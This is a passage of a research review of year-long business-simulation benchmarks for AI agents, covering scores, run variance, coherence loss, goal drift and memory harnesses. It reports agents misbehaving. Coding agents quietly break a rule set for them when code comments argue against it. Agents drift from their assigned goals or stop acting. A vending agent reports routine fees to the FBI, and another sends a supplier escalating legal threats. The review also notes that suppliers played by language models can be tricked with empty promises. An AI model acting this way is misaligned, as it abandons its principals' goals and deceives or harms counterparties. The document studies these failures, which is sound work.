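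The models also divided their product development budgets differently. Competitors quickly copy improvements made for everyone but are slower to copy those aimed at a single customer group. Claude Fable 5 spent 88% of its development budget on targeted improvements, Claude Opus 4.8 spent 51%, and Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt within 59 days in all three runs, spent 11%.

Some of the analysis was quite sophisticated. On day 231 Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that grouped customers by joining date and subscription plan to see who was cancelling. Among the early customers, 71% of those on one plan had cancelled when their renewal came up, compared with 3% on another. The model used these rates to forecast the following week's revenue.

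Strategies varied among the successful models. Claude Fable 5 kept a small customer base to the end and revised its plans until late in the run. GPT-5.6 Sol grew fastest, then let its customer numbers fall to zero by day 420, but still finished with over $11 million. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million partway through one run, but its best completed run ended with $33,000. These comparisons cover only a few models, mostly in their best runs, so they don't establish why some models succeeded.

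Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents about the new deadline. No model ended with more than its starting cash, and they conclude that models are weak at short-term goals too. But a new company may need more than 50 days to earn back what it spends on finding customers. Running the script for the same 50 days would show whether a profit was possible.

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain et al., 2026) simulates a simpler startup with eight employees and $200,000. The agent accepts contracts from six clients, assigns employees to each contract and advances the clock through a simulated year. Every completed contract raises the salaries of the employees who worked on it, so the payroll only grows. Repeated work for one client builds trust, which can halve the work that later contracts need. About a third of the clients are dishonest. Once the agent accepts one of their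 contracts, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes nearly impossible to meet. The agent can identify these clients only from its record of failures, and the harness deletes everything older than 20 turns unless the agent has written it in its notebook.

Twelve models played on three seeds each. Only Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 consistently finished above their starting money, and each averaged more than $1 million. Claude Opus 4.6 led with $1.27 million, and GLM-5 made $1.21 million while spending about a tenth as much on model calls. Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also averaged a profit, and the other seven lost money. The gap between the top models and the rest opened after about 60 simulated days, so a two-month version might well have had the same leaders.

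He et al. call notebook use the strongest predictor of success. The top three models wrote between 2.7 and 10.6 notes per 100 turns, and eight of the other nine wrote fewer than one. In the published averages, the rank correlation between notes and final money is about 0.66 across all 12 models but only about 0.33 among the nine below the top three, so most of the link comes from the leaders.

Writing notes isn't enough if a model doesn't act on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 4.6 notes per 100 turns, more than GLM-5, yet went bankrupt in two of its three runs. On turn 7 of one run, it noted a correct formula for checking whether a contract was feasible and a rule to take one task at a time. On turn 8, it accepted four contracts without inspecting any of them. He et al. describe this as a gap between reasoning and execution. The benchmark's instructions to run several tasks at once whenever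 possible may also have contributed.

### The best model changes with the business

*Vending-Bench 2* and the startup benchmarks each test one kind of company. *EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models in three year-long simulations. One is an open-source vending simulation with no bargaining. In another, the agent is a freelancer who takes on paid tasks and must rest to avoid burnout. In the third, it manages a content platform, choosing one of four measures each day to keep the number of daily users from shrinking.

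Gemini 3 Pro earned the most in the vending business ($11,272, about twice as much as Gemini 3 Flash) and as a freelancer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on the content platform and last as a freelancer. On the platform, it produced 643 mediocre items while the runner-up produced 326 better ones, and this worked because the simulation rewarded quantity more than quality. Claude averaged 1,595 daily users, while three human experts who had 15 minutes to get used to the controls averaged 1,404. Hu, Xia and colleagues didn't test people on the other two businesses because a run takes several hours and it is hard to stay attentive for that long.

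The scores in *EcoGym* give a rank correlation of 0.20 for the vending and freelance businesses, 0.40 for vending and the platform, and −0.32 for freelancing and the platform. With only nine models, none of these is distinguishable from zero. All three simulations last a year and use similar harnesses, so length alone doesn't make two tests rank models alike.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online retailer with products and suppliers based on data from Alibaba's marketplaces. The agent has ¥100,000 and 365 days to run up to four stores. Each tool call uses up minutes of a ten-hour working day, so research leaves less time for selling. The agent pays suppliers at once, but the money from a sale is held in escrow for nine days, then goes to a separate account until the agent withdraws it.

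This delay can bankrupt a profitable shop. Two of GPT-5.5's five runs failed on day 17, before any revenue arrived. Across all 90 runs, agents were overdrawn on 177 days, and on 66 of those days the separate account already held enough to cover the shortfall.

GPT-5.6 Sol finished with an average of ¥1.43 million, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with ¥805,000 and GPT-5.5 with ¥702,000. Three of the 18 entries finished with less money than they started with. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview came fifth and was the best open-weight model. Most of the team that built the benchmark works on Qwen, but the code is public, so others can check the results.

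This benchmark also lets us compare bargaining, a skill that short arenas test, with results over a whole year. Fan and colleagues score bargaining by how much of the gap between a product's resale price and the supplier's secret minimum an agent captures. Claude Opus 4.7 bargained best but finished eighth in money, while GPT-5.6 Sol was seventh in bargaining and first in money. Across all 18 entries, the two rankings correlate at about 0.68, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.87. That is encouraging for short bargaining games, but both scores come from the same runs, and the field mixes older and newer models, which pushes the correlation up.

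Agents learned little from their own trading. An agent that remembered the best price it had won from a supplier should have paid less on later orders, but for 16 of the 18 entries, repeat orders cost more than they would have if the same prices had come in random order. Agents also rarely changed what they charged. Price changes made up 0.66% of all tool calls, while shipping orders, listing stock, withdrawing money and moving on to the next day made up 72%.

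### Whether scripts beat models

The benchmarks differ in what they report and in who controls the other side of a deal.

| Benchmark | Models | Runs each | Reported score | Best result as a multiple of starting money | Who decides suppliers' or clients' terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | 63 | 5 | mean | 31 | a language model |
| CEO-Bench | 16 | 3 | best run | 12.6 | rules |
| YC-Bench | 12 | 3 | mean | 6.4 | rules |
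| EcoGym | 9 | 3 or 5 | mean | – | mostly rules |
| E-Commerce Bench | 18 | 5 | mean | 14.3 | rules (a language model writes the messages) |

In CEO-Bench a script beat every model, while in the football-management simulation every model beat the careful script. The difference is probably due in large part to how the designers chose the scripts. Chen and colleagues tried many versions of the CEO-Bench script and kept the best, whereas an agent gets only one attempt per run at a world it has never seen. If the search used the same seed as the test, part of the script's lead comes from hindsight, and it would be fairer to choose the script on one seed and score it on another.

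The script followed a nearly fixed policy and earned more than any model. It never changes its prices, and it spends its advertising and targeted development on a few customer groups. Outscoring the models therefore didn't require much adaptation, although Chen and colleagues present CEO-Bench as a test of adapting to a changing world. Adaptation may matter more at higher scores, since the script's $15.76 million is far below their loose estimate of the most that anyone could earn, about $2.2 billion.

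YC-Bench also includes a script that always takes the best-paid contract and assigns every employee to it. He and colleagues expected a language model to do better, since the script never checks whether a client is honest. Gemini 3 Flash played much like the script, repeating the same four commands each turn. It accepted 12 contracts from dishonest clients and failed all of them, but it still averaged $394,000 and came fifth of 12. A simple routine can evidently beat a model that reasons more but acts poorly on its reasoning.

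### How much runs of the same model vary

E-Commerce Bench shows how much of the variation between runs comes from the model. Its market follows fixed rules, so two runs with the same actions end with the same amount of money. The wording of suppliers' messages and their advertised delivery times can differ between runs, but prices can't. Each model's results still varied widely between runs. The standard deviation was 22% of the mean for GPT-5.6 Sol, 88% for GPT-5.5 and slightly more than 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen3.7-Max ended one run with ¥6,290 and another with ¥358,790.

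The published spreads in Vending-Bench 2 are smaller, between 5% and 19% of the mean for the top ten, even though a language model plays the suppliers and can quote different prices each time. If those figures are standard errors, the standard deviations would be 11% to 42%, still less than for many models in E-Commerce Bench. Unpredictable suppliers therefore don't seem to be the main source of variation, and bankruptcy probably matters more. A vending machine costs $2 a day and is hard to bankrupt, while a retailer with its cash tied up in stock can fail within weeks, so one bad month may decide the whole run.

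Bankruptcies also make the choice of score important. Chen and colleagues rank models by their best run, while Fan and colleagues average all five runs, including failures. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in two of its three CEO-Bench runs. If a bankrupt company counts as zero, the model's mean is $3.8 million, a third of the figure in the table. The order of the top three would stay the same, but the two failures matter to anyone planning to rely on the model.

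Three runs are too few to measure the risk of bankruptcy. A model that goes bankrupt in half its runs has a one-in-eight chance of surviving all three and appearing safe.

### Suppliers who believe promises

Chen and colleagues object to Vending-Bench because the language model that plays a supplier can reward an agent's unrealistic promises. For example, an agent might promise to order 10,000 cans a month from next year in return for half price today, but the simulation ends before next year, so the agent never has to keep the promise. Fan and colleagues worry that an eloquent agent could talk a supplier below its own minimum price, which would make the benchmark a test of how well agents trick language models.

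Andon Labs accepts that this can happen. It describes a perfect strategy that includes bargaining prices down to zero, because a supplier played by a language model can be tricked into giving its goods away. But the objections are based on how the suppliers work and don't show how much the leaderboard scores depend on empty promises.

E-Commerce Bench avoids the problem by using fixed rules to set every price and decide whether to accept an offer, while a language model only puts the decision into words. One supplier, Ridge Express, opens at ¥149.81 for a product that resells for ¥199.75, and its secret minimum is ¥101.27. The software rejects any deal that doesn't match the price the rules have set, so no promise can push the price below that minimum. Accepting the opening price captures about half of the available range, and the models averaged between 60% and 81%.

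The fixed rules also make negotiation less realistic. Real suppliers give discounts to customers who credibly promise steady orders, but in E-Commerce Bench an agent gains nothing by honestly making such a promise. Suppliers there respond mainly to how quickly the agent raises its offers, and become firmer when it raises them fast. A simulation that let suppliers believe promises, and penalized the agent for breaking them, would test persuasion more realistically but would be harder to make reproducible. CEO-Bench leaves some room for persuasion, since customers' judged reactions to an agent's social-media posts affect how fast its company grows.

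### Whether the benchmarks agree on the best models

Eleven models appear in both CEO-Bench and E-Commerce Bench, and their rankings on the two correlate at about 0.44. With so few models, the true correlation could be from about −0.2 to 0.8. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked in the top four of the 11 on both. GPT-5.5 ranked third in E-Commerce Bench's retail simulation but ninth in CEO-Bench's startup simulation.

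CEO-Bench results correlate even less with results from the solo track of the football simulation, at about 0.18 across 11 shared models. Kimi K2.6 came second of 15 in football, but its best CEO-Bench run lost 96% of the starting money. Part of the disagreement is noise, because several mid-ranked models in CEO-Bench finished only a few thousand dollars apart.

Claude Opus 4.8 made more money than Claude Opus 4.7 in both CEO-Bench and E-Commerce Bench, but Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench. Because these year-long tests rank the two models differently, a short arena's ranking of them could not match all three.

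## How do agents lose coherence or drift from their strategy?

An agent that ends a simulated year with little money may have lost track of the facts, drifted from its plan or from its assigned goal, or stopped acting. The final balance can look the same in all these cases, so researchers have to read the record of what the agent did to tell which happened.

### Telling the failures apart

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), in which agents run a simulated online shop for 365 days, describes a clear case of an agent losing track of the facts. On day 282 of one run, Qwen3.7-Max's record wrongly gave day 285 as the end of the simulation, so the agent stopped filling empty places in its shop even though 83 days remained. It noticed the mistake only after day 285 had passed. Its plan and goal were sound, since a shopkeeper who is about to close shouldn't look for new products.

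An agent may drift from its plan even when it has the facts right. In other runs, Qwen3.7-Max gradually searched less for new products and repriced less often, and mostly reacted to suppliers' delays and price changes. Supplier checks rose from 14% to 34% of its remaining tool calls. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in a related way in FM-Bench, where it wrote a note about spending its idle cash but never acted on it.

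Goal drift is a change in what the agent is trying to achieve. An agent managing a fund with orders to minimise carbon emissions might start buying the most profitable polluters, and do so very competently. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that such drift is hard to catch in real time because each action looks plausible on its own.

Agents can also stop acting. In one MerchantBench run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that its shop could not recover. It then took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 decision windows, although it still had useful moves.

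An agent need not stick to its first plan. The people who played MerchantBench sold cheap products at first, moved to more expensive ones as their cash grew, and went back to cheaper ones when an expensive experiment sold badly. A change of plan is justified if it follows from evidence the agent had at the time and still serves the assigned goal, even if it turns out badly. A stated reason alone does not justify a change. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 cut its shop from 47 products to three because it concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. In the simulation each product has its own demand, so the change was deliberate but based on a false belief.

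### The original Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025) contains the best-known examples of these failures. The paper tested nine models, all since superseded, by giving each $500 and a simulated vending machine. It reported averages over five runs of up to 2,000 messages each. The harness showed the agent only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save unlimited notes. The score was the value of the agent's cash and unsold stock.

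Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844 after five hours. But in its worst run Claude sold nothing and ended with $476, and only three of its five runs made a gain. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, often because of a simple misreading. For example, a supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived, although they could come later in the day. It tried to restock, got an error because the storage room was empty, and treated the error as a crisis, when it only needed to wait for the arrival notice.

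In Claude's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent also misremembered the rule for going bankrupt. It announced that the business had closed, and when the $2 daily fee kept leaving its account, it reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. When reminded to continue after that, it insisted that the business was dead. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. An o3-mini agent spent about 1,300 messages describing tool calls in text instead of making them.

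Agents rarely recovered. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up early, but hundreds of messages later it noticed that an arrival email was dated after its failed attempt to restock. It worked out that the goods had come and started selling again.

These runs usually began with a factual mistake and ended with the agent no longer managing the machine. The mistake often came early. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, stopped selling after an average of eight days. A two-week test with one delivery could therefore have exposed the mistake, but showing how seldom the agents recovered takes a longer run.

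Backlund and Petersson also tested whether agents broke down when their context filled up. For each model, they compared the average day the 30,000-token history filled up with the average day sales stopped. The correlation was only 0.167, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its history was full. They concluded that growing input length could not be the sole cause of the breakdowns.

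The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without that model, the correlation rises to about 0.81 (calculated from the published averages). Gemini's average and minimum results are identical, which suggests its figures come from a single run. Even a high correlation wouldn't prove that full contexts cause breakdowns, since a model that writes more each day both fills its context and reaches the 2,000-message limit in fewer days.

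The test is also weak evidence about forgetting. The harness drops old messages once the history is full, but an agent may not need a lost fact until weeks later. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after the history filled, so forgetting could have caused their failures. The other two stopped before it filled, so forgetting can't explain theirs.

GPT-4o mini, the only model tested with different memory sizes, did worse with a 30,000-token history than with a 10,000-token one, and worse still with 60,000 tokens. This fits with context rot, but the model is small and old, and its runs varied a lot.

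### What Andon Labs reports about current models

Andon Labs reports that every model's tool use fell over time in the original simulation, whereas the best models on Vending-Bench 2 keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year. AI Engineer's *Vending-Bench* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Petersson, describes the same change in the company's real vending machines. The agents struggled at first, ran the machines acceptably about six months later, and eventually found the job so easy that the company moved on to a café.

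Most of the failures Petersson described in newer models are errors of judgement or conduct. When the team asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours, it replied that they were the best hours because there were no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at any other time. An agent can make this mistake on its first day, before it has a long history to confuse it.

A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent lost coherence. Petersson linked Claude Opus 4.8's poor result to Anthropic's statement that it had removed a part of training meant to develop business skills. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by restoring that training.

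### How an agent keeps running but stops managing

MerchantBench shows that milder breakdowns persist in 2026 models. The agent runs a shop that holds no stock. It starts with ¥2,000 in cash, a ¥1,000 security deposit and room for 50 products, and can make decisions every 12 hours. When a customer orders something, the simulation automatically buys it from the supplier and has it sent, so the shop can keep earning money while the agent does nothing.

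Neglect still costs money, but gradually. A new listing reaches full visibility after 14 days, then fades to about 55% after three months and 30% after six, according to the published formula. Demand also changes with the seasons, and refunds and bad reviews arrive well after the decisions that caused them.

Shi and colleagues tested eight models under two harnesses, running each combination three times for a total of 48 year-long runs. ReAct is a minimal harness, while Hermes adds tools for code, planning and memory. To measure whether an agent stayed active, they calculated, for every 30-day period, the share of decision windows in which it made at least one tool call, and took the lowest share.

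| Operator | Harness | Final assets | Activity in the worst 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people (average) | – | ¥217,610 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Hermes | ¥59,460 | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hermes | ¥52,930 | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ReAct | ¥40,890 | 99.4% |
| Rule-based script | – | ¥24,480 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Hermes | ¥23,960 | 17.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | ReAct | ¥20,660 | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ReAct | ¥6,560 | 30.6% |

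The best combination reached 27.3% of the human average, and six of the 16 combinations finished below the script. The three human players had no experience of online retail and played one run each, over five days. That is a small sample, but the gap would still be wide even if their average were far off.

Qwen3.7-Max's figure of 11.1% means that it acted in about seven of 60 windows in its worst month. Under ReAct, the share of windows in which it acted fell from 68% in the first quarter of the year to 23% in the last. The run continued and orders came in, but the agent closed window after window without taking any action in the shop. The team's summary of *MerchantBench* describes this as "long-running does not necessarily mean long-horizon".

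Staying active did not guarantee good management, however. Across the 16 combinations, activity in the worst month and final assets have a rank correlation of about 0.36 (calculated from the published averages), with a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.7. Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes earned the most despite its low activity, though its results varied widely between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol was active almost constantly under ReAct but earned less than under Hermes, and the script made little even though it acted in every window.

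The people also chose better products. Their average listing rose from the 56th percentile of demand in June to above the 80th in December and January, while most of the models improved less, or less steadily. So part of the human lead probably reflects judgement as well as persistence. It could also be that poor results made the agents inactive, rather than inactivity causing the poor results.

### Experiments on goal drift

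In these business simulations, the goal stays fixed and nobody argues against it. To study goal drift directly, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. The stocks fell into two groups, so buying for one goal worked against the other.

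The agent encountered the competing goal in one of two ways. In some runs, it received news stories and investor emails criticizing the fund's direction, though none told it to change its goal. In others, its instructions set a temporary goal, such as making profits until the fund reached a certain size, and the agent then had to notice that it was time to return to cutting emissions.

The team scored drift by comparing each run with a baseline run without pressure or a temporary goal. If an agent put 80% of its available money into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift through action was 0.2. Drift through inaction was the share of the final portfolio still in the wrong stocks, minus that share in the baseline. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

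When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit scored 0.51 to 0.93 for drift through action, and those told to minimise emissions scored 0.25 to 0.37. Drift fell sharply when agents were told to ignore the other goal completely. Agents had more trouble returning to their original goal after pursuing a temporary one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps on the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. Agents were generally worse at selling their old holdings than at choosing new ones.

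In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models from 2025. Their score is based on the fund's current holdings, so an agent that drifts and then corrects itself can return to zero. All the newer models resisted 30 steps of pressure almost perfectly. The team then gave the models the transcript and portfolio of a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted and had them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the original goal.

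Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently after taking over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had spent 32 steps on a temporary goal. Several other models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, although their instructions told them to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. Recovery also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first despite pressure to treat the sickest, most of the newer models recovered fully.

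*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) used comments in a program's code to pressure agents to break a rule. Agents completed 12 programming tasks under a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, while the comments contained arguments for the other value. GPT-5 mini broke the pro-speed rule in every run by the ninth task, but it showed little drift when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

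Some of this may not be drift. A comment warning that a shortcut is unsafe gives the agent new information, and a careful engineer might also refuse the shortcut. But we would expect the engineer to raise the concern with whoever set the rule instead of quietly breaking it.

Goal drift is also easier to see in these experiments than it would be in a real company, because there are only two goals, the right action is usually clear, and the agent in the pressure tests repeatedly receives arguments against it. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) criticises earlier work for this binary choice and for measuring no consequences beyond an artificial drift score. There is no agreed alternative, since proposed measures are still early and unstandardised, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026).

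### Competing explanations

Agents may drift because of their accumulated history, and what that history contains may matter more than its length. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary-goal phase with an equally long message that repeated one token, goal drift was much lower in nearly every case, so length alone doesn't seem to explain it. A false belief in an agent's notes, by contrast, can shape every later decision. Clearing the transcript and notes while leaving the shop or fund as it is would show whether the history is causing the drift.

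Agents may also drift because they imitate their own past behaviour. Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text and found that the models performed worse as the number of these examples grew. They call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations with ordinary drift were not statistically significant. An agent that copies random text also can't call its tools, so it is scored as maximum drift even if it never adopted another goal.

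Menon and colleagues tested this more directly by having each model pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewriting the original instructions to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept maximising profit, while Claude with extended reasoning and the GPT and Gemini models switched to lowering emissions. To separate imitation from the other effects of a long history, a researcher could keep the history's length and facts the same and replace only the agent's past actions with better ones. If its next actions improve, imitation is the likelier cause.

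A third possibility is that agents wait because waiting rarely produces an error or a complaint. This could explain why agents were slower to sell old stocks than to buy the right new ones. Backlund and Petersson found that removing the vending machine's daily fee didn't increase GPT-4o mini's sales, and that the agent got stuck waiting for the next day. But Kimi K2.6 said it stopped because its shop was beyond saving. To test this, an evaluator could add only a charge for each empty decision window. Agents that wait because it costs nothing should become more active, but an agent that has lost track of its task probably won't.

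An agent can show ordinary bad judgement even in a short run. The café's opening hours and the misread delivery dates are mistakes an agent could make on its first day. If a fresh copy of the agent makes the same choice when given the correct facts, the length of the run isn't the cause.

In the 2025 vending runs, bad judgement probably caused the model to lose coherence at first, and the history then prolonged the problem, because each message declaring the business dead stayed in the text the model read next. Imitation of earlier behaviour is the best-supported explanation of goal drift, though most of the evidence comes from older models. The history's role in MerchantBench is still unknown, because Shi and colleagues read the records of their runs but did not rerun them with the history changed.

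A good first test would be to restore Kimi K2.6's shop from day 104 many times, giving some copies of the agent the full history and others only the shop's accounts. If only the copies with the history gave up, something in the history would be the cause. If both groups gave up, the fault would be in how the model judges a struggling business, which a short test could detect.

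## How much of a long-run score belongs to memory and context management?

If an agent's history can lead it to give up on a shop, its score depends partly on the harness, the software that controls how much of that history it sees. Two teams could run the same model on the same simulated business and get different results because one harness keeps a fact that the other drops.

### Why an agent can't keep everything

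If messages average 500 tokens, a Vending-Bench 2 run totals 1.5 to 3 million tokens, too many for a one-million-token context window. Cost becomes a problem much earlier because every call resends the history. An agent that kept everything for 2,000 turns of 500 tokens each would process about a billion tokens, compared with about 59 million for an agent that saw only the latest 30,000.

In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and models from the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 families. The models became less reliable as the input got longer, even on very simple tasks, though the decline was uneven. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Chroma, the company that published the report, works on retrieval for AI applications, so it benefits if long inputs look unreliable.

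Peng and colleagues count a decline as context rot only when the text the model can see causes it. If an agent forgets to order stock and its shop becomes harder to run, the decline comes from the state of the shop, and clearing the context window wouldn't fix it.

### Following one order through each method

Suppose an agent running a vending machine orders 120 cans on day 40, for delivery on day 47. On day 44 the supplier emails that the cans will come on day 52. If the agent forgets the order, it may buy the same cans twice. If it forgets the new date, it may spend five days chasing a delivery that isn't late. The agent takes ten turns a day, and each turn adds 500 tokens to its context.

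The simplest method drops the oldest text once the history reaches a limit. With a limit of 30,000 tokens, the agent sees its last 60 turns, or six days. The order disappears on day 46 and the supplier's email on day 50. On day 51 the agent sees an almost empty machine and no sign that anything is on its way, so it orders again.

Compaction replaces the older text with a summary. The summary might read "drinks ordered, awaiting delivery" and leave out the quantity, or give the old date. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey by Chen and colleagues, describes ACON, a system whose developers found that generic summaries lose details that later steps need. The order has to survive only one or two summaries, but a lesson such as "this supplier is always late" has to survive all of them. If each summary keeps the lesson 90% of the time, it has a 48% chance of lasting through seven.

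In SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 project-sized programming tasks that Peng and colleagues discuss, none of the 71 runs that used compaction passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. If compaction made no difference and the runs were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 750 tries. But Peng and colleagues point out that the runs that used compaction may have already been failing. A stuck agent keeps going for longer, so it is more likely to fill its context window.

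With retrieval, a store outside the context window keeps the full record, which the agent searches as needed. The order isn't lost, but an agent that doesn't suspect a pending order has no reason to look for one. A search for "drinks order" may return twenty old orders, or the original confirmation with the wrong date. Outdated facts seem to be a serious problem for these systems. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark on which seven systems averaged 27.9% accuracy and did worse as later information revised the facts. They cite another study in which irrelevant sessions made retrieval less reliable well before the store was full.

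A notebook's usefulness depends on the agent's habits. The agent can fail to write the order down, write "day 47" and never correct it, or write the right date and ignore it. In YC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored its own rule one turn after noting it. Wrong notes also stay in the notebook, where later steps can reuse them as if they were correct, which *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* calls history error accumulation. If the agent writes 210 cans instead of 120, its sales forecast, prices and next order may be consistent with one another but all wrong.

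Some harnesses, such as FM-Bench's, start a fresh conversation at every decision point and give the agent its notebook and a summary of the current situation. In the vending business, that summary could list "120 cans, due day 52" straight from the simulation's records. The agent can't lose track of the order because the harness designer thought to include it. But the agent will know why it ordered so many, perhaps because of a forecast of hot weather, only if it wrote the reason down.

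Developers can also train a model to decide what to keep. The model's weights then hold its note-taking skill, but the order itself still has to be in a note or in the visible text.

An agent may not use the right fact even when it still has it. Of the 95 failed multi-agent runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough to recover in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that a restored agent would repeat. These runs were mostly short, with a median of nine steps in one group and 33 in another, so forgetting may account for a larger share of failures in a year-long simulation.

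### Experiments that change only the history

Researchers can measure the effect of an agent's record by rewriting it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a simple task, with a dictionary in the prompt that assigned five-letter words numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word and added its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

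Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, so 100 turns of text barely reduced their accuracy. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell, and making the models larger didn't help. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text continues a record full of errors with more errors.

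Qwen3 models with thinking on didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This fits the goal-drift experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied its past behaviour only when extended reasoning was off. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect, and asking them to check their answers didn't fully remove it. Deleting the earlier history reduced it.

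A model loses little by deleting its history in this task, because it can work out the total again from the words and the dictionary. But a business agent that deletes its history may lose the only record of a supplier's promise. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on long real-world tasks.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds in four social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone does better if all cooperate. Each agent saw between 0 and 80 of the previous rounds. Cooperation fell as agents saw more history in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 21% when it saw 80. Some of the declines were small, such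 as Mistral-7B's from 38% to 35% in the Trust Game.

To separate the effect of content from that of length, they kept 80 rounds visible in the Trust Game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested this way, but less when they kept more of the real rounds. The content of the history therefore affects cooperation even when its length is fixed.

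This doesn't show that the agents were misreading their real histories. A record of 78 friendly rounds is good evidence that a partner is trustworthy, so cooperating is a sensible response. In a market where one supplier really does cheat, an agent with a cleaned-up history would keep paying that supplier.

Explicit reasoning often made the decline worse. In the game where the difference was largest, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time at 80 rounds when it stated only its move, but 6.9% of the time when the prompt told it to reason first. Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning improved results, but only in models trained to think. Step-by-step prompting, which Liu and colleagues used, didn't help in the adding task either. The tasks also differ in what a model reasons about. It can work out a sum without looking at its old mistakes, but when deciding whether to trust a partner, it often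 goes through the past betrayals one by one.

### The harness gap on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest measurement of a harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions they need compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

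| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Adapter's cost as a share of Standard's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 47% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 56% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 40% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 46% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 49% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 66% |

The best scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. At the same reasoning effort, the gap ranged from 36 to 81 percentage points. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and reasoning switched off beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting, costing about $17,000 to $23,000 compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness. On the 167 combinations of game and effort that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

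OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers an explanation based on tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI doesn't give a score for each change alone, so their separate effects are unknown.

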